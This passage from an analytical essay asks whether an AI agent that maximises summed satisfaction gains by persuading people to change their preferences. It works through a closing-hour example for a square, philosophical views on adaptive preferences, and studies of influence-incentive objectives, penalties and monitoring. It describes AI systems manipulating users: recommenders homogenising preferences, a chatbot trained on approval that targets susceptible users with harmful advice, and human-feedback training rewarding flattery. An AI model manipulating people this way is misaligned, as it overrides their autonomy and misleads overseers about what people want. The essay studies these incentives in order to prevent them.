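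With the paper's illustrative values, someone whose taste is 0.8 standard deviations from the average doesn't explain it and gets the average output. Someone two standard deviations away explains enough to get an output about 1.6 standard deviations from the average. Beyond about four, people do the work without AI. The output fits worst for people about 0.87 standard deviations away, who are just close enough to accept the average output.

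The effect can compound if developers train the next AI on these outputs. That AI predicts less variety in people's preferences, so unusual users have to work harder to get what they want, and some stop trying. The outputs eventually become identical if everyone has to use the AI, tastes lie within fixed limits, and explaining those tastes never gets easier. If people can work without AI, this doesn't happen, because the most unusual people stop using it and their work brings variety back into the training data.

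When people's outputs converge but their preferences don't, they are accepting text that fits them less well to save effort. An agent that learned its users' preferences from the texts they accepted would mistake this for growing agreement about what they want.

### Systems already in public use

None of the studies described here shows a deployed system homogenizing people because doing so raised its score. The Habermas Machine comes closest, since its developers trained it to win endorsement and its users converged. But the evidence comes from experiments that lasted a few hours at most, and the developers did not reward convergence or test whether the machine produced it because it increased endorsement.

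Some systems that governments and cities already use are designed to find agreement that already exists. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes vTaiwan, a public consultation process that has involved more than 200,000 people since 2014 and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. One of its main tools, Polis, lets participants rate one another's statements, then maps the differences in opinion and picks out statements with broad support. Seeing the map might also influence what people think.

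In Winterthur, Switzerland, a committee of 37 randomly selected residents used an algorithm to help divide 381,500 Swiss francs among cultural projects. For half of the budget, the algorithm gave each member an equal share that could go only to projects she had voted for. The members decided on the other half together. The equal shares let members with unusual tastes fund something they like without winning over a majority.

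The organizers also worried that group discussion favors middle-of-the-road projects. They used members' votes to seat people with similar tastes together first, so that minority interests could be heard, and then seated everyone in mixed groups.

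## Whether satisfaction gained by changing people counts

The organizers in Winterthur made an effort to protect unusual tastes. An agent that maximizes the sum of satisfactions has no reason to do so, because when a taste disappears, so does any dissatisfaction from not meeting it. When the fifth resident starts to want 22:00, the score for the square rises from 46 to 50. Whether those 4 points make anyone better off depends on why satisfying a preference is good.

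### Two readings of preference utilitarianism

According to preference utilitarianism, the best act is the one that most satisfies people's preferences overall. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguish two readings. Österberg defends the satisfaction reading, on which it is good that people get what they want, whatever that is. Rabinowicz defends the object reading, on which the things people want are what is good.

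Both readings concern only what people want for its own sake. If the fifth resident wanted 02:00 only to catch a night bus, the hour itself wouldn't matter under either reading. We assume instead that she loves the square late at night, when it is cool and almost empty.

Rabinowicz (1996), in the Swedish paper *Värde grundat på preferens*, gives the example of a rainforest that we may want to survive even in an imagined case where nobody cares about it anymore. On the object reading, its survival would still be good in that case, because our actual preferences determine what is good in imagined cases too. On the satisfaction reading, the forest's survival would satisfy no preference in that case, so making people indifferent to the forest would be as good a remedy as saving it.

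The fifth resident's change of mind is therefore a real gain of 4 points on the satisfaction reading. On the object reading, it gains nothing when judged by what she wants now, because she values late evenings in the square and gets no more of them after the agent persuades her.

This verdict depends on what kind of wish the fifth resident has. Rabinowicz distinguishes simply wanting to understand the theory of relativity from wanting to understand it only for as long as the wish lasts. Many tastes are of the second kind. A person who enjoys late nights out doesn't usually want one on an evening when she would rather be asleep. If the fifth resident's wish is like that, she loses nothing when it disappears, even on the object reading. That reading protects convictions better than tastes, and a preferred closing hour is probably closer to a taste.

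Each reading has an awkward consequence. Rabinowicz asks how it can be good for people to get what they want if nothing they want is good. He adds, following the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, that people who cared only about having their wants satisfied would have no wants to satisfy. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) argue that the object reading isn't a form of utilitarianism, because it allows things to be good in a world where nobody wants anything. Suppose that years ago the fifth resident lost interest in late evenings without anyone influencing her. If her old preference still settled what was good, the agent would have a reason to keep the gate open until 02:00 even though nobody wanted it open that late.

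Van Roojen (1996) describes a version that avoids this result, in which what is good for a person in each situation is what she would want in that situation if she were well placed to judge. But the agent may then gain again by changing what people want, since an early closing can become good for the resident once she wants it.

The choice between the two readings therefore matters less than it seems to. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, argues that they need not disagree about how well off anybody is. His example is a man who wants humans to colonize Mars but stops wanting it before they do. A supporter of either reading can add the rule that a desire counts only if the person still has it when it is fulfilled. With that rule, the persuaded resident gets her full 10 points on both readings. Anyone who wants to deny the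 agent its gain has to claim that the preferences people held before the agent acted still have authority afterwards, and has to defend that claim separately.

### The case for counting the gain

A year later, the fifth resident might sleep better, like the square at dusk and say she is glad the caretaker talked her round. If she would also vote for 22:00 in a secret ballot, she isn't agreeing just to end a meeting. Refusing to count her 10 points would then mean treating her contentment as worth less than that of neighbors who always wanted 22:00.

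Those neighbors' preferences also had outside causes, perhaps parents who went to bed early. If having an outside cause disqualified a preference, hardly any would count, so a critic has to say which causes disqualify one.

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke gives an example of a joint decision. Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains and Ben wants the sea. They can't afford both, and they want to go together, so anyone trying to satisfy them both should try to change what one of them wants. Zinke challenges people who disagree to explain why existing preferences should take priority over ones that don't exist yet.

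Zinke is less comfortable with an imagined machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes people want whatever is already the case. It would produce the most satisfaction possible, yet few of us would feel obliged to use it on everyone. Appealing to people's preference against such interference may not settle the matter, because an agent could change that preference first, and then nobody would object to the rest.

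Zinke suggests satisfying existing preferences where possible and changing them only where it isn't, to separate the honeymoon from the machine. This rule gives very little protection when one decision binds everyone. Any disagreement about the gate makes it impossible to satisfy all five residents, so once the agent has ruled out a second square and a ban on music, it may start changing people. The rule also doesn't specify whom to change. As Zinke concedes, its appeal seems to come from a concern for autonomy, which has no natural place in a theory where only satisfaction matters.

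Education is the most respectable example of changing what people want. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes a government program in rural India that taught women to expect more from life. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The program clearly changed their preferences, but that would be an odd reason to object to it.

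However, the women came to want things they didn't have. An agent that maximizes satisfaction would have had a reason to cancel the program unless it expected the water to arrive soon. Education often makes people harder to satisfy, so its good reputation does little to justify an agent that changes people only to make them easier to satisfy.

### Sour grapes

A hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences that adjust to what is available "adaptive". In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his book of the same name, he asks why satisfying wants should be the standard for social choice when those wants may come from a process that preempts the choice. A utilitarian would find no loss in barring the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he can't have them. In the same way, a caretaker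 could close the gate at 22:00 until the fifth resident got used to it, and then cite her approval as the reason for closing it.

La Fontaine ends his version of the fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. That defense is fair when the grapes really are out of reach, but it is weaker for the square, because the agent could open the gate any night.

Adaptive preferences may also fail to guide an agent. Elster argues in *Sour Grapes* that if people's preferences adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them. Every closing hour would then score 50, and the agent might as well choose the one that suited itself. Real people are less pliable, but a more persuasive agent comes closer to that situation.

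Elster's concept covers only part of what an agent might do, because it refers to an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable (LibreTexts, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). The economist Amartya Sen gives an example closer to deliberate persuasion. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), he imagines somebody poor, exploited, overworked and ill, whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen finds it impossible to believe that this person is doing well just because he is happy. He also points out that people can still value a thing they have learned to be happy without, so contentment doesn't prove that the old wish has gone.

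Sen distinguishes between treating satisfaction as good in itself and using it to judge how good other things are. If satisfaction is used only to judge closing hours, the square has not improved, because the gate closed at 22:00 before the fifth resident changed her mind and still does. Both situations score 6 points under her old preferences and 10 under her new ones. The gain of 4 appears only if satisfaction is good in itself and the two scores are comparable, which Kulkarni and Neth's axioms don't establish.

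In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum adds that women's preferences have often adjusted to their second-class status, so a standard based on satisfaction favors the status quo. She wants societies to guarantee certain entitlements, such as political participation and bodily integrity, whether or not people currently ask for them. This is a strong objection to an agent that talks people out of wanting a vote, but it gives the fifth resident little protection, since late access to a square is hardly a basic entitlement.

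Discounting people's satisfaction because they may have adapted to their circumstances also carries a risk. A wheelchair user who says she likes her life may be right, and an official who attributes her answer to adaptation is replacing her judgment with his. Nussbaum's approach limits this risk by focusing on what people are able to do, which leaves them free to turn down what they are offered.

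### Expensive tastes and cheap ones

In a 1981 essay on equality, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a society that gives people whatever they need to be equally satisfied. One member, Louis, sets out to acquire expensive tastes. Once he has them, he is less satisfied than everyone else on the same income, so the society has to give him more. Dworkin thought this was unfair to the others and concluded that a just society should equalize resources instead of satisfaction.

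The fifth resident also has an expensive taste, since moving the closing time from 22:00 to 02:00 would give her 4 points and take 16 from her neighbors. But she may never have cultivated this taste, and it is expensive only because of who lives around her. If the other four worked late shifts, wanting 22:00 would be the expensive taste.

A planner that has to pay for Louis's tastes would also save money by teaching everyone to like cheap things. Parents do something similar when they raise a child to enjoy plain food, and few people object. But the child can spend the money she saves on something else, whereas the fifth resident gets nothing for giving up her late evenings except that she no longer misses them.

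Under Dworkin's approach, each person gets a fair share and decides how to use it, so the planner doesn't benefit from making anyone's tastes easier to satisfy. With a single gate, a fair share might be the lottery that keeps it open until 02:00 on one night in five. G. A. Cohen, another philosopher, objected that equal shares are hard on people who can't help having expensive tastes. His objection is a reason to give the fifth resident more, not to change her tastes.

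### Earlier and later selves

Zinke quotes a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone injects you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have enough to satisfy it at once. If every satisfied desire made your life better, the injection would greatly improve your life. Parfit proposed counting only preferences about one's life as a whole, since most people would rather not live as addicts, even with a guaranteed supply.

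We could likewise ask the fifth resident whether she would prefer a life in which she loves late evenings but seldom gets them, or one in which somebody has persuaded her to stop loving them. Her answer may differ before and after the persuasion. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) uses adoption to illustrate this difficulty. A person who values her friends and her charity work would rather not have a child, but she knows that if she adopted one she would prefer being a parent. Asking which preferences she would like to have doesn't help, because her answer to that is likely to change too.

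Pettigrew favors treating a person as a series of selves and taking a weighted average of their preferences. Suppose the fifth resident, as she is now, would regard being persuaded as a loss of 5 points on top of the early closing. Persuasion is then worth 1 point to her present self and 10 to her later self. With equal weights the average is 5.5, which is less than the 6 she has if the agent leaves her alone. If the later self counts twice as much, the average is 7 and the agent persuades her.

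Pettigrew proposes this method for people making choices about their own lives. It is less suitable for an agent choosing on someone's behalf, because the agent would create the later self whose preferences decide the outcome.

Using later approval as a test has the same weakness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it influenced are happy with it once they know how it worked. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a reluctant person to adopt a child. She comes to love the child so much that, when she learns of the methods, she is glad the government used them. Her approval is sincere, but the government still violated her autonomy. Requiring approval in advance would stop this government, but it would also rule out much honest persuasion, since people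 seldom approve of a change of mind before they have heard the reasons for it. Approval before or after a change is useful evidence, but it isn't enough without knowing how the change came about.

### What a group loses when everyone agrees

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called for "experiments of living", partly because they would show people which ways of life are worth adopting. If the fifth resident stops staying out late, her neighbors can no longer learn from her what they are missing. Nobody's satisfaction falls, so the loss doesn't appear in the agent's score. The loss is small in one square, because the next square may still stay open late, but it would be much larger if one system served most of the world's squares.

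Mill also thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. If the other four have never tried a late evening, the fifth resident is the best judge in the square, and the agent chooses to persuade her only because she is outnumbered. However, Mill's test could also support the change, because if she tried early evenings for a year and really preferred them, her verdict would be good evidence in their favor. Mill did not object to persuading people, or even pleading with them, as long as nobody forced them.

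### Four routes to the same agreement

The agent could get the fifth resident to want 22:00 in at least four ways.

| Route | What the agent does | Does she hear anything false? | Would it work if she knew how it worked? | What could bring the old wish back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good reason | Introduces her to a sick neighbor whom voices in the square keep awake, and she comes to care more about his rest than her evenings | No | Yes | His recovery |
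| Flattery | Tells her that refined people like her prefer early evenings | Probably | Probably not | Seeing through the flattery |
| Concealment | Never mentions that a band has offered to play there after midnight, so she slowly loses interest | No | No | Hearing about the band |
| A pill | Gives her a tablet that removes her liking for late evenings | No | Yes | An antidote, if there is one |

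Each route brings the total to 50. If satisfaction is all that matters, the agent should simply use the cheapest.

To separate the good reason from the others, a better test than truth is whether the influence could still work if she knew about it. The agent that conceals the band's offer tells her nothing false, and the pill works without telling her anything, so truth alone can't rule them out. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, builds a theory of well-being on this test. In this theory, satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation, meaning one that could explain the preference only if it stayed hidden from her. Concealment fails the test, and flattery usually does too.

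In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) responds to an earlier version of the argument by saying that Colburn hasn't shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Some cases support Bruckner. A man might take up the piano to impress someone, without ever admitting it to himself, and still get forty years of real enjoyment from playing. So covertness seems more useful for judging what the agent did than for judging what the new preference is worth. The fifth resident may truly enjoy her early evenings even though the caretaker had no right to trick her into liking them. But an agent whose score includes that enjoyment still has a reason to trick the next person.

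Consent matters most in the case of the pill. If she asks for it because she is tired of missing her late evenings, taking it resembles taking a drug to stop craving cigarettes, but if the caretaker slips it into her tea, it is an assault. Her consent has to come before the agent starts changing her, because otherwise the agent could produce the consent too. Consent also can't be necessary for every legitimate influence, since children don't agree in advance to the tastes their parents teach them.

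Being able to reverse a change limits the damage if it turns out badly, but doesn't make the change legitimate. Flattery may wear off within a week, while learning to read is almost impossible to undo. The conditions that could bring the old wish back matter more. When the sick neighbor recovers, the fifth resident has no further reason to give up her evenings and may start to want them again. The pill keeps working whether or not the neighbor recovers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. If so, the first route gives her something new to weigh, whereas the others leave her reasons for staying out late as good as before.

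Even a good reason can be suspect if the agent chose it only for its effect. Suppose another resident has recently lost her husband and would be much less lonely if people sat in the square until 02:00. A fair-minded agent would tell the four about her as readily as it told the fifth about the sick neighbor. An agent that maximizes the sum probably wouldn't, because persuading four people usually takes more effort than persuading one.

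The sick neighbor needs his sleep whatever the agent's motive for mentioning him, but the fifth resident can't know whether there is an equally strong reason on the other side. Courts accept one-sided advocates because the other side has one too, and the square has only one agent. Van Roojen suggests that some supporters of the object reading believe people's preferences matter partly because people are good judges of what suits them. If they are right, one-sided persuasion makes those preferences less informative. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan 2026) makes a similar point about advanced AI. A system may become very effective at satisfying wants it helped to create, and those wants are then no longer independent evidence of what is good for people.

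A good test is therefore whether the agent would also have persuaded the majority, but an observer can't tell from one conversation. They would have to compare many disagreements and check whether the agent persuaded the side with weaker reasons or the side with fewer people.

### Whether it is unfair to change the easiest people

An agent that changes whoever is easiest to change may treat people unequally, even if it says only true things and gets their consent. When friends choose a restaurant, the one who minds least often gives way. This seems fair because being easy to persuade is then a sign of having little to lose. But someone may also be easy to persuade because she is lonely, trusts the caretaker or has no one to help her answer his arguments, and then she isn't the one who loses least by giving way. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained picked out users who would reward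 harmful advice rather than users who had little at stake.

On the satisfaction reading, this is hard to describe as a burden. The persuaded resident goes from 6 points to 10 while her neighbors' scores stay the same, so she seems to be the one who benefits. Anyone who thinks she has given something up must be judging by her old preferences or by the value of late evenings themselves.

A complaint about influence remains whether or not this satisfaction counts. The four flexible people whom the agent overrode in favor of one stubborn person ended up satisfied, but they lost all their influence because they were willing to change. If the same people give way about the gate, the street lamps and the last bus, they will eventually want whatever their less flexible neighbors want. This wrong is separate from deception or coercion because it would remain even if every conversation were honest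 and every change voluntary.

Taking turns would be a natural remedy, as it is for friends who disagree about restaurants, but people who have come to like the outcome seldom ask for a turn. The fifth resident won't complain that she was always the one to change, because she no longer wants what she gave up. Someone else would have to notice, and would need a record of what she wanted before.

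## Objectives and constraints that remove the incentive

With a record of the fifth resident's original preference, the residents' association could also keep scoring the agent by it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare this objective with seven others in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They find that each of the eight either can lead to influence people may not want or is so cautious that the agent may be unable to do anything useful.

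### A model of one person who can change

In a standard Markov decision process, one fixed reward function scores everything the agent does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" θ the person can be in. This state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the agent's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the designer has to decide which θ to use when scoring it. Parkes and Procaccia's earlier model uses the preferences people hold when the agent decides.

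What an AI system should do can depend on which of a person's preferences are used to judge it. Suppose a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system earns 100 points each time it shows him another. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time, the system breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third. It should never show him conspiracy theories if judged by his original preferences, but always should if judged by his new ones.

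Carroll, Foote and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the courses her cognitive state could take, compared with an agent that always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy influences her. The definition covers good influence as well as bad, so a tutor who does best by teaching has an influence incentive too. If persuading the fifth resident and leaving her alone tie for the highest score, the objective creates no incentive to persuade her, but the agent may still do so.

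The theorem concerns agents that score each step by the person's current preferences. It covers cases with two cognitive states, where a certain action permanently moves the person from the first to the second and nothing is random. If some policy achieves a higher long-run average score per step after the change than any policy can without it, then every optimal policy makes the change, provided the agent plans far enough ahead. The agent loses score once by making the change but gains at every later step, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss.

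The same arithmetic applies to the square if θ stands for the whole preference profile. If the agent wins over the fifth resident, it loses 10 points in the first month and gains 4 in each later month. Without discounting, an agent with a three-month planning horizon would lose 2 points overall by persuading her, and one with a four-month horizon would gain 2.

Limiting how far ahead the agent plans can therefore make persuasion lose more satisfaction than it gains, but it can also rule out useful projects. Repairing the lamps lowers satisfaction by 3 points at first and adds 1 in each later month, so the repairs produce a net gain only for an agent that plans at least five months ahead. No planning limit would allow the repairs and prevent the persuasion. Short horizons also encourage some kinds of influence. Clickbait attracts clicks today but loses users' trust later, so a system that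 looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight choices of whose preferences count

| Objective | Preferences used to score the agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each step | The agent gains by making her easier to satisfy |
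| Final reward | Those she holds at the end, applied to every step | The agent may do anything that she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | Those she held at the start | The agent ignores later changes of mind and may make her miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the agent | The agent gets no credit for helping her improve on that course, and influence may still pay |
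| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at each step, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, with later steps ignored | Clickbait still pays, and the agent can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and influence may still pay |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold | Often only inaction is allowed |

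ParetoUD requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by the standard of every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that no change would make better by one of these standards without making it worse by another.

Existing training methods resemble some of the weaker objectives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues liken recommender systems trained on long-run engagement to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken standard training from human feedback to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins them over by flattering them or hiding information can therefore earn a high rating.

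Initial reward may not remove the incentive completely, even though the agent gets nothing for changing the person's standards. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, after which he would hate it. Because initial reward is based on his original ambition, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it, even though he is unhappy at every step. The change in Derek's preferences is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted. Natural-shifts reward fails in the same way if he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

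### The objectives applied to five residents

Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that their model could describe a group if the reward function represented the group's combined preferences, but they don't develop the idea. The following extension to the square is not a published result. It measures dissatisfaction by squared distance in hours, so the best closing time is 22:48 and the loss is 12.8.

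If the association scores the agent by initial preferences, the loss stays at 12.8 whatever the agent persuades the fifth resident to want, because the score no longer depends on what people want after the agent has acted. The drawback is that the agent also ignores changes in preferences that it did not cause. Suppose the four early residents come to want midnight because their working hours change. By current preferences, the best closing time is now 00:24, with a loss of 3.2, but the agent keeps closing at 22:48, with a loss of 16. Ruan describes a related danger, in which an AI delegate pursues a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her ability to revise it.

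The incentive can also return through people's behavior. If the fifth resident starts propping the gate open, an agent scored by initial preferences has a reason to talk her out of liking late evenings, because she would then stop propping it open and the agent could close it at 22:48. Her change of mind would not itself raise the agent's score.

The association could update the record every January, but a patient agent would then gain by persuading her in December. An agent that planned only to the end of each year would have no reason to do this, but it would also order no lamp repairs after August.

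Final reward makes the problem worse because it scores every month by the preferences residents hold at the end. Suppose the gate closes at 22:00 all year, and the fifth resident wants 02:00 until the last day, when the agent persuades her to prefer 22:00. On the original scale, which subtracts a point for each hour between the closing time and a resident's preferred time, her new preference adds 4 points to each of the twelve months, so the agent gains 48 points.

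A natural-shifts reward would account for the four residents' new working hours. However, nobody can observe what people would have wanted without the agent, and that depends on what counts as inaction. For example, residents would form different habits around a gate that stayed open all night than around one that closed at midnight.

Constrained real-time reward forbids any act that changes what people want, so the agent can't homogenize their preferences. The constraint rules out ordinary decisions as well as persuasion, since almost any new closing hour will change some people's habits and eventually what they want.

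ParetoUD can apply to the group's total or to each resident separately. If it applies to each resident, everyone has a veto. Suppose the gate would close at midnight if the agent did nothing. An earlier hour would be worse for the fifth resident and a later one worse for the other four, so the closing time must stay at midnight, with a loss of 20 instead of 12.8. The rule also covers preferences that nobody holds yet. Even if all five residents wanted 22:00, the agent could not move the closing time there if it could make one of them want 02:00. A more persuasive agent can induce a wider range of preferences, so the rule permits it to do less.

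Applying the rule to the group's total doesn't solve this. At present 22:00 gives a better total than midnight, but it would give a worse one if everyone wanted 02:00. If the agent could make everyone want 02:00, the rule wouldn't allow it to choose 22:00.

In a large group, ParetoUD is too strict, unlike the Pareto axiom, which forbids too little. It would let MoveOn's staff do almost nothing, because it forbids any cause that even one member might come to dislike. It would still allow a second square with its own late closing time if nobody had to bear any cost or noise.

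### Making influence more expensive

A designer can penalize the agent for influencing users' preferences rather than forbid it from doing so. Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the simulated recommender that drove a cohort of users to the same preferences. They first trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender, which lets designers check a system before they release it.

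They then trained a recommender on the sum of three scores. The first was the usual engagement, which reflects users' current preferences. The second was based on how well the same items matched users' initial preferences. The third was based on how well the items matched the preferences users would have developed if they had seen random items, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Preferences used to score the items | Long-run recommender, no penalty | Long-run recommender, with penalty |
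|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, a large loss for a company that already uses a long-run recommender. But the penalized system's engagement was only about 8% below the 5.71 that a next-step recommender achieved without a penalty. The penalized system's higher sum is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximize that sum. It is more informative that the system kept most of its engagement while staying close to what users would have wanted without it.

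These figures come from training with full access to the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized recommender on their predictive model instead, the sum was almost as high, at 15.52. The model was less accurate in evaluating the manipulative recommender, whose sum it estimated at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly. Real users would be harder to predict because their preferences depend on much more than the content a site shows them. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to clicks.

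In the square, a penalty of this kind would weaken the incentive without removing it. Suppose the agent's loss is the average of three losses, calculated from residents' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had without the agent. If the fifth resident would never have changed her mind on her own, persuading her to want 22:00 reduces the average loss from 12.8 to about 9.2, so the agent gains 3.6 instead of 12.8. The penalty therefore works only if persuading her takes enough effort to outweigh the smaller gain. It also discourages harmless changes, since a designer can't list every acceptable change.

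Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits instead of a price. They treat preference change as the thing to govern, because people form preferences partly through using technology and no system can avoid influencing them. They criticize ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real cases. Their system would maximize an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints:

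1. It may not create much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
2. She must largely endorse the outcome when she looks back on it.
3. Its influence on her preferences must stay within a budget.
4. It may not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
5. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because the system has helped to shape the person who looks back. The budget limits how far the system can exploit this. At each step, the system measures the distance between the preferences it expects the person to have and those it would expect under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. The budget limits both the distance at each step and the sum of the distances over the whole period.

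Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person can ever be from the baseline, however slowly she gets there. The second limit counts a lasting change again at every step. Keeping a resident two hours from her baseline for a year uses 24 hour-months, so over a long enough period a fixed budget rules out any lasting change of a given size. That would restrict flattery, but also good education, unless the baseline already included that education.

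Kanwal and Tran leave the problem of many users open. In the square, a limit of one hour per resident would still permit a lot of homogenizing. The agent could move the four to 23:00 and the fifth to 01:00, which would reduce the loss from 12.8 to 3.2. The limit would at least make the agent spread the burden across residents. If they shared one budget of hours, the agent would use it on the fifth resident first, because moving her reduces the loss most per hour.

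### Changes that an average hides

Penalties and budgets both depend on measuring how far people's preferences have moved, and the group's average can hide this movement. If the agent persuaded all five residents to want 22:48, the average preferred hour wouldn't change, but the loss would fall from 12.8 to zero. A limit on movement in the average would therefore permit complete homogenization. Kanwal and Tran's formula has a similar gap even for one person, because it compares expected preferences. A policy that is equally likely to move that person's preferred hour an hour earlier or an hour later counts as no influence.

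Averages also hide large changes in small groups. Suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users by three points on a five-point scale and leaves everyone else alone. The average changes by only 0.06 points.

The remedy is to track changes separately for each subgroup and to record the spread of opinion as well as its average. Detecting a change within a subgroup can take far fewer people than detecting its effect on the overall average. Suppose the 2% subgroup shifts by half a standard deviation, and researchers compare people who use the system with similar people who don't. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 63 subgroup members in each group, which means surveying roughly 3,150 people per group if they sample at random. Detecting the resulting change in the overall average would take about 157,000 people per group.

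This calculation assumes the researchers know which subgroup to look at. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could pick out its targets by their favorite color, which surveys would not normally include. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms, about two or three for every 50 subgroups tested at the 5% level. It makes sense to start with the likely targets under this argument, who are the people whose views were furthest from the system's decision and those who are easiest to persuade. Their social surroundings may matter too, since Grisold and Schneider hypothesize that AI influences opinion more in groups of similar people than in mixed ones.

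Monitoring makes it possible to enforce a limit on influence, but it leaves all of the argument's premises in place. It also requires records of what individuals want and how easily they change their minds, which is the same information an agent would need to choose whom to influence. These records would be safer with an outside body than with the agent or its developer. Finding a comparison group may become the hardest part, because few people will be unaffected by a system that a billion others use.

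### Rules for decisions and rules for messages

Parkes and Procaccia's axioms restrict only which option the agent chooses. An agent that must choose the Condorcet winner can still send messages until the option it prefers becomes the Condorcet winner. Such an axiom leaves all five premises in place, and it lowers the score whenever it rules out the highest-scoring option. Preventing persuasion requires rules about what the agent may tell people.

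AI developers have published rules of this kind. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells the company's models not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It says that if a model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign, which is close to Colburn's test for covert influence. It also asks the model to be wary of "homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity."

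OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for how its models behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). When it announced a 2025 revision of the Spec, it listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" as part of helping users make their own decisions.

The incentive to homogenize preferences depends on the agent being able to change what people want. Rules against dishonest influence partly remove that ability, if the model follows them. Little is lost if they rule out only flattery and concealment. A stricter rule against steering people at all would also prevent some useful advice, such as a doctor urging a patient to stop smoking.

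A rule against homogenizing is harder to follow than a rule against manipulation, because it concerns the combined effect of many conversations. A model could make millions of people more alike by giving each of them the same honest, persuasive argument, without breaking a rule in any single conversation. Neither the model nor the user could detect this from one exchange, so enforcing the rule requires tracking effects across whole populations.

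Written rules also compete with whatever else developers and businesses reward. According to OpenAI's announcement, users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines, within limits the company sets. Experiments by Jiang, Li and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues suggest that a business's sales instructions, or training on user approval, can lead a model to depart from such rules.

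### Several outputs instead of one

Serving people separately means that one decision no longer binds everyone, and it may be possible more often than it seems. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that people often attach conditions to their preferences. For example, they may accept a certain behavior only on request, or want it to depend on the user's age. When raters choose between two answers, the resulting training data lose these conditions, and the dislikes of a minority may disappear in what the paper calls a "tyranny of averages."

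Some people want an AI system to imitate a human companion, and others dislike it. If developers must choose one behavior for everyone, some users will be dissatisfied, and the system could gain by changing their minds. If the system imitates a companion only on request, both groups can have most of what they want. However, users then have to know what to ask for, and developers must build and test more versions. Some people will also object to what others receive, and serving users separately can't satisfy them.

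Giving everyone their own AI doesn't guarantee that different views survive. *Habermolt* describes a public platform where each user has an AI representative that interviews them, remembers their views and deliberates with other representatives on their behalf. On a measure where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 when the representatives wrote them from memory and 0.649 when they interviewed their users about the topic first. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase.

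Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But representatives hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747). Longer records of what users thought didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that the models filled gaps in their knowledge with their own usual answers. Users may have disagreed as much as before, but the group's decision would not have reflected it. Interviewing people on each topic restores some of the variety but uses up the time the representatives were meant to save.

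### Assistants that hold people to their old values

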